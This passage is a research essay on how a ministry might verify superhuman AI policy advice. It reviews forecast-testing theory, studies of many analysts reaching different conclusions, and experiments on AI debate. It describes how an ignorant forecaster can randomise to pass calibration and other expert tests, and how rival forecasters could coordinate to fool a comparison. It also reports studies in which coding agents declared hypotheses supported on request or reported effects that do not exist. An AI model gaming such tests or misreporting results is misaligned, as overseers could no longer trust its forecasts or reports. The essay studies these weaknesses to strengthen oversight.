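Arvind Narayanan, one of the many researchers who wrote the Fragile Families paper, and Sayash Kapoor make a broader claim in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argue that many important tasks have high irreducible error, which no forecaster can avoid because the events are partly random. They think humans are already close to this limit in forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, and predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at this, particularly teams of them using simple automated tools.

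Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* examines a similar argument by Daniel Reeves. In a 2010 study, Reeves and colleagues found that prediction markets on sports and film revenues were only 3% to 6% more accurate than simple statistical models. The post replies that sports are unusually hard to predict because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched.

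The author compares the two subjects using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and always guessing 50% scores 0.25. The markets improved on 0.25 by 0.04 for sports, about a sixth of the possible improvement. Professional forecasters on the website Metaculus improved on it by 0.13 for mostly geopolitical questions, about half of the possible improvement.

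This shows that the limit for sports doesn't apply to politics, but it doesn't show how much of the remaining half anyone could remove. Astral Codex Ten gives a 70% chance that AI will far surpass the best humans. The evidence so far fits either view, since AI systems have probably only just matched top human forecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

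Even an AI that far surpassed human forecasters might give only modestly more accurate probabilities. Astral Codex Ten considers an event that will happen and that a prediction market puts at 50%. Using rough comparisons with earlier advances in forecasting and chess, it estimates that the best possible AI would put the event at between 54% and 62% on average. A ministry choosing between two policies could benefit from even a small improvement, but it would rarely see a correct forecast that differed wildly from what good human forecasters expected.

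If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, there will be little superhuman knowledge about society for anyone to audit. Officials could also use the limit on forecasting accuracy as a simple test. If the best forecasters usually miss the youth employment rate five years ahead by two points, an analysis with a stated margin of error of 0.2 points is not credible, whatever its argument.

But even if AI systems can't predict more accurately than a good economist, they could still be more persuasive, or write more than any economist can read, and the ministry would still have to find the flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. That offers a ministry limited protection, because approving a bad wage subsidy may not harm the official's own interests.

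## The case for testing the forecaster instead of the argument

A ministry that can't check how an AI system reasons can still check how often it is right. It could ask System A for many forecasts and score their accuracy, ignoring the reasons given for them. Flaws hidden in an argument can't mislead a ministry that doesn't read it, and the method works just as well for forecasts that come from learned patterns. Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence about an expert. But economists have proved that a forecaster who knows nothing can pass almost any test of this kind that real experts reliably pass, unless the tester has another source of information, such as a second forecaster.

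### Calibration

An expert test is a rule that passes or fails a forecaster by comparing forecasts with outcomes. The most familiar one checks calibration, which means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) quote the political psychologist Philip Tetlock's results for pundits between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave rosy ten-year scenarios a 65% chance, but only 15% came true. Pessimists gave bleak scenarios a 70% chance, but only 12% came true.

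A common calibration score groups the forecasts by probability and adds up

share of forecasts at p × (how often the event happened − p)²

for every probability p that the forecaster used. A perfect score is zero. Suppose it rains every second day. A forecaster who says 50% every day scores zero. One who says 10% before every dry day and 90% before every wet day scores 0.01, which is worse, although anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would prefer the second forecaster.

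### How to pass without knowing anything

Suppose System A must forecast each month whether youth employment will rise, and the ministry checks only that the average forecast matches how often it rose. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows how to pass such a test. System A forecasts 50% in the first month. After that, it forecasts 100% whenever its past forecasts add up to less than the number of rises, and 0% whenever they add up to more. The two totals always differ by half a rise, so after 100 months the average forecast is only half a percentage point away from the actual frequency, whatever happened to employment.

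This trick fails a calibration test, because many of the 100% forecasts can turn out wrong. No fixed rule is guaranteed to pass one, since employment might fall whenever the rule gives 50% or more and rise whenever it gives less. But Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who chooses partly at random can be almost certain of good calibration on every possible sequence of outcomes. This works because the outcomes can't be matched in advance to random choices. The forecaster in Perdomo's example, who switched at random between 50% and slightly more, used the same idea.

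The proof treats forecasting as a game against Nature, which picks the outcomes. A forecaster who knew Nature's probabilities could pass by announcing them. By the minimax theorem, a basic result in game theory, a player who can randomise in such a game does just as well choosing first as choosing second. So some random strategy must pass nearly as often without any knowledge of Nature's probabilities.

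In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni showed that the problem isn't specific to calibration. Take any test that reaches a verdict in finite time and gives a forecaster who knows the true probabilities at least a 95% chance of passing. An ignorant forecaster has a strategy that also passes at least 95% of the time, whatever happens. Olszewski and Sandroni extended this to tests with no time limit. They consider three properties that a tester would want:

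1. The test rarely rejects a forecaster who knows the true probabilities.
2. The test needs only the outcomes so far and the forecasts made along the way.
3. An ignorant forecaster can't be almost sure of passing.

A test can have any two of these properties but not all three. Fining forecasters who fail doesn't help, because if every true expert would accept the terms, an ignorant forecaster can also accept them without expecting a loss.

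*Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) shows with an example how randomness protects a forecaster from failing a test. Suppose the ministry compares System A with a benchmark that treats each year's rise or fall in youth employment as a coin toss. Over ten years, the benchmark gives every possible sequence a chance of 1 in 1,024, and A passes if it gave the actual sequence a higher chance. A picks one sequence at random, gives it no chance, and gives each of the others a chance of 1 in 1,023. It fails only if the sequence it ruled out occurs. If A always ruled out the same sequence, it would be certain to fail when that sequence occurred, but because it picks at random, its chance of failing is only 1 in 1,024 whatever happens.

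The ministry could stop this trick by requiring A to beat the benchmark by a wide margin. But employment might really be as unpredictable as a coin toss, and the ministry would then reject an expert who said so. The theorems depend on the promise not to reject true experts, whatever the truth is.

The proofs also assume that the forecaster knows the test, or at least how likely the ministry is to use each possible test. Olszewski and Sandroni show that no single strategy lets an ignorant forecaster pass every test, so a secret test may help if the forecaster can't guess how the ministry chose it. Sandroni and Shmaya point out in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (2013) that the general proofs don't show how to find a winning strategy. Researchers have, however, found efficient strategies for passing calibration tests. A good record is still some evidence of knowledge if nobody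 has tried to game the test, but it is much weaker evidence if someone trained an AI system to pass.

### Adding a second forecaster

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008) avoids the impossibility by comparing two forecasters. Its test uses a likelihood ratio, the probability that one forecaster gave to everything that happened divided by the probability that the other gave to it. If one of them knows the true probabilities, the test can identify which one within a fixed time, to any desired precision. The exception, described in Kavaler and Smorodinsky's *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019), is when the uninformed forecaster makes nearly the same forecasts as the informed one, but then it hardly matters which of them the ministry follows.

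Suppose System A gives each of a series of independent events a 70% chance, System B gives each a 50% chance, and A is right. Every event that happens multiplies the ratio in A's favour by 0.7 ÷ 0.5, or 1.4. Every event that doesn't happen multiplies it by 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 0.6. If seven of the first ten happen, the ratio is about 2.3. The number of events that typically gives evidence of 100 to 1 is

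ln 100 ÷ (0.7 × ln 1.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.6) ≈ 56.

If the true probability is 60% and A forecasts 60%, the same evidence takes about 229 events. These are typical figures, and luck can easily delay the result. In the first case, B would still be ahead after 56 events about one time in 20, and it takes about 120 events to have a 90% chance of reaching 100 to 1.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also explain why adding a rival forecaster helps so much. Suppose a coin toss each month sets the chance of a rise in employment at either 70% or 30%. A forecaster who can't see the coin should say 50% every month, so a test that doesn't reject true experts has to pass anyone who says 50%. If a second forecaster can see the coin, then after about 56 months that forecaster will typically have given the actual results 100 times the probability that the first did.

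*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) strengthens the calibration test by adding a rival forecaster. In its cross-calibration test, the tester looks separately at each combination of forecasts. Suppose that in some months one forecaster gives a 40% chance that unemployment will rise, while the other gives 30%. Unemployment can't rise in both 40% and 30% of those months, so if the forecasters disagree in this way often enough, at least one of them must fail. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes whatever the others do, while an ignorant one fails for all but a small set of possible truths. "Small" is a technical term from topology here, and doesn't tell us how likely it is that an ignorant forecaster will fail.

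Like these tests, debate lets a judge who can't evaluate one system alone decide between two. But the tests need one side to be informed, rather than honest as in debate. Two copies of one model suit a debate, but they would make poor rival forecasters because their forecasts would be nearly the same, so comparing them wouldn't show whether either was right.

### How many outcomes a government sees

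A government that introduced one employment scheme a year and judged each after five years would wait 60 years for 56 outcomes. It would have replaced the AI system long before then. The outcomes would not be independent either, since one recession could make several forecasts wrong at once.

Researchers who run experiments can gather outcomes faster. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2016), 208 experts forecast how 15 treatments would affect people's effort at a task. That is a large study, but 15 yes-or-no events at 70% against 50% would typically give evidence of only about 3.4 to 1. Numerical forecasts contain more information, so a ministry that asked for them might need fewer outcomes. It could also ask about smaller matters that it can check sooner, such as next month's hiring in each region, but skill at those may not carry over to predicting the effect of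 a new subsidy.

### When neither forecaster knows the truth

A comparison can only find the better of two forecasters, and both may be bad. Kavaler and Smorodinsky give an example in which a fair coin decides whether it rains. One forecaster always gives a 60% chance of rain and the other always gives 10%. After about ten days, the likelihood ratio typically favours the first by 100 to 1, although 60% is wrong too. A ministry that knew only the ratio might mistake it for strong evidence that the first forecaster was right.

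Rival forecasters can also game a test that compares them to pick one who knows the truth. Foster and Vohra describe a 2009 theorem by Olszewski and Sandroni showing that, if none of them knows it, they can still produce false forecasts that pass whatever happens, without coordinating. A single ignorant forecaster can do the same if it knows both the scoring rule and how its rival makes forecasts, because it then effectively knows the test. This is another reason to avoid using two copies of one model, since each could work out what the other would forecast.

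Feinberg and Stewart offer a partial remedy. They prove that under a stricter version of cross-calibration, no two ignorant forecasters can both pass, except on a set of outcomes that is small in the same technical sense. The stricter test can reject some true experts, and it works only if the forecasters can't coordinate their random choices. Forecasters who coordinate can act as one and pass. A ministry that bought both systems from the same company would have trouble ruling out such coordination.

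### Testing a single forecaster after all

If the ministry has no suitable rival, it can drop another assumption and restrict the theories a forecaster may submit, as Pomatto does. Suppose the ministry knows that a subsidy has the same chance of success in every town, and requires System A to name that chance in advance as a whole percentage from 0 to 100. If there are enough towns to tell the 101 possible answers apart, a forecaster who guesses at random has about a 1% chance of naming the right one.

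Pomatto compares the forecaster with an imaginary rival who starts with no strong opinion about which of the allowed theories is true and learns from the data. The forecaster passes if it gave the actual outcomes a higher probability than the rival did. Pomatto proves that if any test can reliably separate informed from ignorant forecasters under a given restriction on the allowed theories, a test of this form can.

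But the restriction has to be strong. Sandroni and Shmaya allow forecasters to be unsure of the success rate, as long as the order of the outcomes doesn't matter to them. This small concession again lets an ignorant forecaster pass any test that uses finite data and is fair to true experts. Olszewski and Sandroni doubt that a tester could justify such restrictions for important economic variables, since it is very hard to show that inflation or national income follows any of the standard models. This is even harder under a new policy, which can change the process itself (the Lucas critique).

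In *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, Stewart (2009) assumes that the tester starts with a probability for each possible theory. A likelihood test can then separate informed from uninformed forecasters with high probability, by her own estimate. The test rejects some informed forecasters, but only when she would soon have learned the true probabilities from the data herself.

A test can also rely on limits to the forecaster's computing power. Fortnow and Vohra (2006), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, design a test for sequences of outcomes that spell out a number followed by its prime factors. A forecaster fails if, after seeing the number, it assigns too low a probability to the correct factors. A forecaster that knows the true probabilities will probably pass, but an ignorant one can be confident of passing only if it can factor large numbers. A second test makes the ignorant forecaster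 act as the prover in an interactive proof, which requires it to solve problems as hard as any in PSPACE.

*Can theories be tested?* (Chung, Lui and Pass, 2013) shows that if an efficient computation generates the outcomes, an efficient but ignorant forecaster can pass every efficient test that is fair to true experts. This result matters for outcomes such as youth employment figures, which don't encode prime factors. Fortnow and Vohra also prove that a test can catch ignorant forecasters if it has more computing power than they do, but a weak verifier has less than the superhuman AI it is testing. Foster and Vohra conclude that a tester should be sceptical when a vastly more complicated forecaster passes a simple test.

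The ministry could also ask for a complete theory in advance that gives a forecast for every possible course of events. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) proves that a test of such theories can pass true experts without letting ignorant forecasters game it. Few human experts would tolerate questions about thousands of events that never happen, but an AI system could answer them. However, this test needs an infinite record of outcomes, and Foster and Vohra note that even a version that rejects forecasters in finite time might take extremely long.

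A newer proposal needs only one outcome. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) defines an expert as someone who can find things out, and tests for this with a contract. Suppose one theory gives the wage subsidy a 75% chance of raising youth employment by at least two points, and a rival theory gives it 25%. The ministry pays a forecasting company 39 million. The company names the result it considers less likely and pays the ministry 80 million if that result occurs. A company that thinks the theories equally likely and can't learn more has a 50% chance of paying the 80 million, so it expects to lose 1 million and refuses the contract.

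Now suppose a company with the same opinion can run a pilot study that points to the right theory 75% of the time. Its chance of paying the penalty falls to 37.5%, and it expects to earn 9 million before paying for the study, so it accepts if the study costs 8 million. To set the terms, the ministry needs to know roughly how much these studies cost and how informative they are. Whitmeyer and Zhang also prove that no contract can deter every charlatan and still be acceptable to every expert. In this example, a company that was wrongly convinced of one theory would expect to earn 19 million and would sign.

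### Forecasts that contradict each other

A ministry can sometimes test a forecaster before outcomes are known. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) do this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* by looking for answers that can't all be right. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give the team at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. A model that breaks this rule has made at least one mistake, although the check doesn't show which forecast is wrong.

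In 2023 GPT-4 often failed such checks, for example by predicting that sports records would get worse in later years. That result is now mostly out of date, but Fluri and colleagues also tested a chess engine that was far better than any human. They took 200,000 positions in which rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game. In 0.09% of them, the rotation or mirroring changed the engine's evaluation by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. A deliberate search for failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling did. Giving the engine eight times as much search reduced its failures by a factor of only three to seven. Superhuman systems can therefore make mistakes that a beginner can recognise, at least when someone knows where to look for them.

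Later work measures how serious a contradiction is. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) imagines an arbitrageur, someone who profits from inconsistent prices, and calculates how much this person could gain whatever happens. One of its checks covers conditional forecasts, which are forecasts of what happens if, for example, the government adopts a given policy. Suppose System A gives these three forecasts:

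- Parliament has a 50% chance of adopting the wage subsidy.
- If Parliament adopts it, youth employment has a 60% chance of rising by two points.
- There is a 20% chance that both will happen.

The last figure should be 50% × 60%, or 30%. Using the paper's formulas, the arbitrageur would replace the three forecasts with about 46%, 53% and 25%. Under a logarithmic score like the one Barnes and Christiano used, the new forecasts score better than A's in every case: if both events happen, if Parliament adopts the subsidy but employment doesn't rise, and if Parliament rejects the subsidy. The ministry would know before Parliament voted that A's forecasts needed correcting.

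Consistency checks are complete, because a forecaster who knows the true probabilities always passes them, but they aren't sound, because a false theory can also be consistent. If A changed its last forecast to 30%, it would pass, even if the true chance of a two-point rise after adoption were 10%. An analysis that treated a permanent subsidy like a temporary one could give consistent forecasts for every region and year, all of them too high. A company could also write a program that adjusted contradictory forecasts until they agreed, without learning anything about how employers behave.

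## Do policy conclusions survive small changes in their assumptions?

An honest system can reliably win a prover-estimator debate only if its argument is stable. Social scientists have studied a similar property by giving many analysts the same data and question. If defensible changes in method reverse the answer, an argument that relies on one method is probably fragile.

### Seventy-three teams and one question

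In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits. All the teams used the same survey, which asks people in 31 countries six questions about what governments should provide. To remove the usual reasons for skewing results, the organisers had every team submit its plan before running its models and made everyone who finished a co-author, whatever they found.

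Seventy-one teams produced 1,253 estimates. About a quarter showed significantly lower support where there was more immigration, 16.9% showed significantly higher support, and the rest were not significantly different from zero. The teams' written conclusions were also split. There were 89 conclusions, because some teams gave separate ones for two measures of immigration. Of these, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 called it untestable with these data.

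Breznau and colleagues then recorded 107 decisions that at least three teams had made, such as how to measure immigration and which countries to include. These decisions explained only 2.6% of the variation in the teams' estimates. The team members' expertise and beliefs explained at most another 1.2%, and 95.2% remained unexplained. If policy arguments are like this, System B could have a record of every major choice System A made and still predict poorly how far A's estimate was from anyone else's.

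Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the study tested several hypotheses, because support for pensions is different from support for public housing. Engzell also points out that most of the estimates were close to zero, like those in the 2014 paper that the teams began by reproducing. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to recreate a common situation, in which researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it, rather than find the best possible test. A ministry is often in the same situation. But Engzell's second point matters for debate, because a prover can choose what to claim. The claim "this survey shows no large effect" held up much better across analysts than the claim "immigration reduces support".

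Other fields have had similar results. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a study in which 29 teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

### Whether the analysts' politics mattered

Before the immigration study began, its organisers asked the researchers whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, compared the answers with the results. After adjusting for the teams' disciplines and experience, they found that pro-immigration teams reported more positive effects than anti-immigration teams. The gap was 0.085 on a standardised scale, enough to move a team from the 16th percentile of estimates to the 63rd. Combinations of five design decisions,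 including whether to measure immigration by the number of foreign-born residents or by each year's net migration, accounted for about two thirds of the gap.

Only nine teams were anti-immigration, and Borjas and Breznau call their evidence exploratory. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, argue that the result depends on a coding error that effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams. When they corrected it, the effect was no longer significant. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, they tried 84 versions of the analysis and found no significant effect in 81. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, reject the criticism and point out that they had already acknowledged their small sample. Two pairs of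 experts with the same data disagree about whether politics affected the results, partly because they classify a few teams' disciplines differently.

### When AI systems do the analysis

AI agents can now repeat these studies for a few dollars per analysis. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) reports giving the immigration question to Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, 20 times each. The agents' estimates were mostly close to those of the human teams. Telling the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy made no detectable difference to the estimates. When told to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code produced nearly the same estimates but declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from two. Codex declared it supported in five runs, up from three.

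Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that an agent's assigned beliefs did affect the results it reported. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds, then chose one to report. Agents with opposing beliefs about immigration had nearly identical results in the first round, but their results diverged as they decided what to try next. The gap between their final reports was 72% as large as the gap between human teams with opposing views. The two studies' findings may differ because Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the models in each run, whereas Miao and colleagues looked at the one the agent chose, which is normally the only one a ministry would see.

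Reading the report carefully would not reliably expose this. Miao and colleagues had another AI system review 160 reported analyses on four topics, and it found no major error in 86% of them. Human experts reviewed 40 of the analyses, and a majority of the experts passed 78% of those 40.

Agents can also report effects that do not exist. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gave four leading agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, while a valid test chosen in advance would do so about 5% of the time. To correct for this, the paper reruns the agent on random parts of the data and checks whether it picks an analysis more often when the numbers happen to favour it. If it picks the analysis twice as often in those cases as it does overall, the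 correction roughly doubles the p-value, which is the chance of seeing a result at least this strong if there is no effect. A p-value of 0.03 would become about 0.06 and no longer count as significant. A ministry that could rerun System A could use this correction without understanding how System A searches.

Sometimes a single analytical choice causes most of the disagreement. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), 150 agents studied ten years of stock-market data. Whether they measured trading volume in dollars or shares explained 95% of the variation in their estimates of its trend. An opponent who knows about such a choice can focus the debate on it. But a list of known choices may be incomplete. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of the choices recovered from one set of AI analyses were missing from a fixed list, and that one of the missing choices changed the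 conclusion.

Gao and Xiao also had agents rerun ten published studies from a management journal in every way that an independent agent considered valid. Where a paper had two main results, the figures here use the better-supported one. For eight of the ten papers, more than 70% of the valid analyses agreed with the published direction of the effect, but for only two papers, more than half also gave a significant result. The claim that a policy helped therefore survives more often than the claim that there is strong evidence it helped.

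### Incredible certitude

Policy analysts often give a single number when their evidence supports only a range. The economist Charles Manski calls this "incredible certitude" and lists several forms of it in *Policy analysis with incredible certitude* (2011). In duelling certitudes, rival analysts make exact predictions that contradict each other. In wishful extrapolation, an analyst assumes without good reason that what happened in one setting will happen in another.

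Manski's best-known target is the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates how much bills before the US Congress would cost. Manski (2014) proposes that the office publish a low and a high figure for each bill, and use a fixed convention to pick a number between them when the accounts need one. Manski reports that academics tend to like the idea, while people with experience in Washington tend to doubt that Congress could cope with it. In a column for VoxEU, Manski concedes that single figures have the great advantage that both parties accept them, but worries that this acceptance won't last.

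### Where the recommendation flips

The wage-subsidy analysis also gives a single forecast, three percentage points. It uses the β of 0.4 from the earlier one-year scheme, meaning that each 1% cut in wage costs raises youth employment by 0.4%. That β may be too high for a permanent subsidy (the Lucas critique), because some firms in the one-year scheme had just hired earlier than planned to claim the money before it ended. Suppose the ministry knows only that early hiring accounted for between none and three quarters of the rise in employment under that scheme. Then β for a permanent subsidy is between 0.1 and 0.4.

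Suppose also that 2.48 million of the 4 million people under 25 would have jobs without the subsidy, and that the payment of 2,000 per worker cuts the cost of employing them by 12.1%. Then

additional workers = 2.48 million × 12.1% × β ≈ 300,000 × β,

and the total cost is 2,000 for every young person in work, including those who would have had a job anyway.

| Share of the earlier rise due to early hiring | β | Rise in youth employment (points) | Total cost (billions) | Cost per additional worker |
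|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 3.00 | 5.20 | 43,000 |
| 14% | 0.34 | 2.58 | 5.17 | 50,000 |
| 25% | 0.30 | 2.25 | 5.14 | 57,000 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 1.50 | 5.08 | 85,000 |
| 75% | 0.10 | 0.75 | 5.02 | 167,000 |

If ministers will pay up to 50,000 a year for each additional young person in work, they should approve the subsidy only if it raises youth employment by at least about 2.6 points. The forecast rise of three points meets that threshold, but a rise 15% smaller would not. The cost estimate hardly changes across the whole range, because most of the money goes to people who would have had jobs anyway.

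Given the flip point, the debaters only have to settle whether early hiring caused more than about 14% of the earlier rise, not the exact value of β. Payroll records might help, because early hiring should leave a dip in hiring after the scheme ended. If ministers were willing to pay 200,000 per additional worker, they wouldn't need the debate, because every value of β in the range would favour approval.

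Ministers can also decide without narrowing the range. Manski argues that elementary decision theory can guide a choice between policies when the forecasts are intervals. One approach is to choose the option whose worst possible mistake is smallest. At 50,000 per additional worker, approving the subsidy when β is 0.1 would waste about 3.5 billion a year, while rejecting it when β is 0.4 would forgo a net benefit of about 0.8 billion. A minister using this approach would therefore reject the subsidy.

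### What a debate should refuse and what it could accept

None of these studies measured ρ, the factor that limits how much an error can grow between a subclaim and the conclusion, so we don't know how many policy arguments are stable in the technical sense. A conclusion can depend on a single choice and still be stable, because a large error in the conclusion then requires a large error about that choice. A judge can settle the choice if it has a right answer. Whether to count dollars or shares has no right answer until someone specifies which is of interest, but a ministry can do that in advance.

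Specifying the question precisely doesn't always make estimates agree. Bertran and colleagues told their AI analysts exactly what quantity to estimate, but on one question, about television news and political views, the valid estimates still ranged from negative to positive. When they gave the AI analysts one human team's full method from the football study, the estimates clustered around that team's result. An honest prover would therefore need to defend its method in detail as well as its answer.

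Combinations of many small choices are harder to deal with. If an honest prover had only one model of the immigration survey, and other reasonable models gave the opposite answer, prover-estimator debate might not accept the prover's conclusion even if it were true. That would be the right outcome, because the evidence wouldn't justify believing the conclusion. The debate also shouldn't accept "approve the subsidy" if the only support is the assumption that β is exactly 0.4.

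Some refused conclusions could be rebuilt with new evidence. Suppose one new study compares regions that introduced a subsidy at different times and puts β between 0.15 and 0.32. Another uses payroll records from a permanent scheme abroad and puts it between 0.05 and 0.30. Both ranges lie below the flip point, so the advice to reject the subsidy is wrong only if both miss the true value. If each range has a 90% chance of containing that value and their errors are independent, the advice is at least 99% likely to be right. Ministers could then rely on the advice, though they would have to give up the forecast of three points.

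More analyses of the same data would not have this effect. Even if all 73 immigration teams had agreed, they would have shared any flaws in the survey. Agreement among AI agents may be even weaker evidence. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, written reviews by other AI systems barely changed how much the agents disagreed, but showing them the five top-rated reports removed much of the disagreement. Gao and Xiao attribute that drop largely to imitation. An estimator that counted the agreeing reports as independent evidence would be far too confident.

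### Whether a better analyst would find a stable argument

The human teams may have missed a stable argument that a more capable analyst would find. Each time such an analyst shows that a choice is wrong, it removes a source of disagreement. Gao and Xiao's agents already do some of this, and in three of the ten published papers the independent agent judged the paper's own headline choice invalid. A better analyst could also find better data, which Engzell suspects might have brought the immigration teams closer together.

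The evidence from humans is discouraging, since Breznau and colleagues found that teams with more expertise agreed with each other no more than other teams did. But we may not be able to infer much about a superhuman AI from differences between social scientists. The data impose a firmer limit, because if they fit both a β of 0.1 and a β of 0.4, even a superhuman AI can't choose between the two without new data or a further assumption, and the ministry would have to check that assumption.

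To test whether the AI's argument is stable, testers could pay rival teams to look for a valid analysis that reverses the conclusion. The testers could then repeat the original analysis on data that nobody involved had seen. This would be a better test than whether other analysts agree with the AI, because they might be imitating it. Testers could also give the AI simulated data in which only they know the true effects. It should find a stable argument where there is an effect and report nothing where there isn't. The agents that Gunsilius and colleagues tested often failed to do this. In the subsidy case, System A would have to use separate sources to show whether β is above or below 0.34, and then correctly predict the result of a regional pilot before it began.

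## Do people judging AI debates get closer to the truth?

The theorems about debate assume that the judge decides every leaf claim correctly. Real judges misunderstand arguments and have their own opinions, so we need experiments to find out whether debate helps them. Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which only one AI argues, usually for the wrong answer half the time.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) describe mixed early results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023 and 2024, debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text the judge couldn't see, but the benefits were less consistent when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

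### Ten unfamiliar technologies

Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. About half the people in each group began with a false general belief about the subject, for instance that supersonic aircraft never existed. Each person chose between the two statements in a pair, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

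| What people did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Heard from a single consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with other people | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with two AI models | 50.5% | 57.1% |
| Read a debate, then voted in groups, with confident votes counting more | 45.8% | 65.3% |

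The gain in the first row is statistically significant, but it is less impressive than it looks because the debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing. The other groups of individuals started at 50% to 52%, so part of the rise may be a recovery from an unlucky start. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. With so few people, the final score has a margin of error of about ten points, so it might be no better than guessing. The debate and consultancy groups also finished only nine points apart, which could easily happen by chance.

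Voting did better than discussion. People who discussed the debate had already reached 63.0% accuracy beforehand, so the discussion added nothing. Confident verdicts were more often right. Of the verdicts people gave alone or before a discussion, 61.3% were right. Among those given with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100, 75% were right, but these made up only about a quarter of the verdicts.

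Weaker AI judges mostly gained nothing from the same kind of debate. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from about 85% to 90%, but that of Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that the models already knew many of the facts, so debate could add little. They also gave three copies of one model conflicting beliefs and made them agree on a verdict, which lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

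### Contested claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied debates about COVID-19, a subject on which many people have strong feelings. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones, and asked them to judge claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. The judges could question the debaters, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o that cited sources for their arguments.

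Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancy sessions. This is stronger evidence than the experiment on unfamiliar technologies, because the two groups of sessions started at similar levels and finished about ten percentage points apart. However, it comes from only 68 people, each of whom judged several claims.

Much of the benefit of debate came from keeping judges from abandoning correct answers. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge kept it 49.3% of the time. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debates. Sceptical judges finished 4.7 points higher with debate than with consultancy, but that difference could be due to chance.

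The judges were also overconfident. Rahman and colleagues scored their final confidence with the Brier score, on which lower is better and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The judges scored 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate. Even after debate, their stated confidence was only slightly more useful than always saying 50%, so a ministry shouldn't take an official's "90% sure" at face value.

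GPT-4o scored 69.8% as a judge of the debates, about the same as the humans. It scored 78.5% when Rahman and colleagues gave it the human participants' backgrounds and beliefs and told the debaters about them. The researchers also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.

### Whether debate beats simply trusting the AI

A consultant who is wrong half the time is easy to beat. A ministry would probably use an AI system that was usually right, and it could accept everything the system said. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested a situation closer to this in *Confirmation bias*. They gave 192 people difficult questions and help from GPT-4, which was right about 75% of the time, and told them that the model was usually but not always right.

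Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. This did not make them more accurate overall, but it helped on questions where the model was wrong. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues conclude that researchers should test whether an oversight method works better than simply deferring to the model.

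But that comparison should consider which mistakes the judge makes, as well as how many. Suppose System A produces 100 policy analyses, of which 90 are sound, and a judge is right about 70% of the sound ones and 70% of the flawed ones. Accepting everything would be right 90 times, compared with 70 for the judge. But the judge would accept 63 sound analyses and only three flawed ones, so the share of flawed analyses among those accepted would fall from 10% to about 4.5%. A ministry might be willing to lose 27 sound analyses to avoid seven bad policies if the bad policies were expensive enough.

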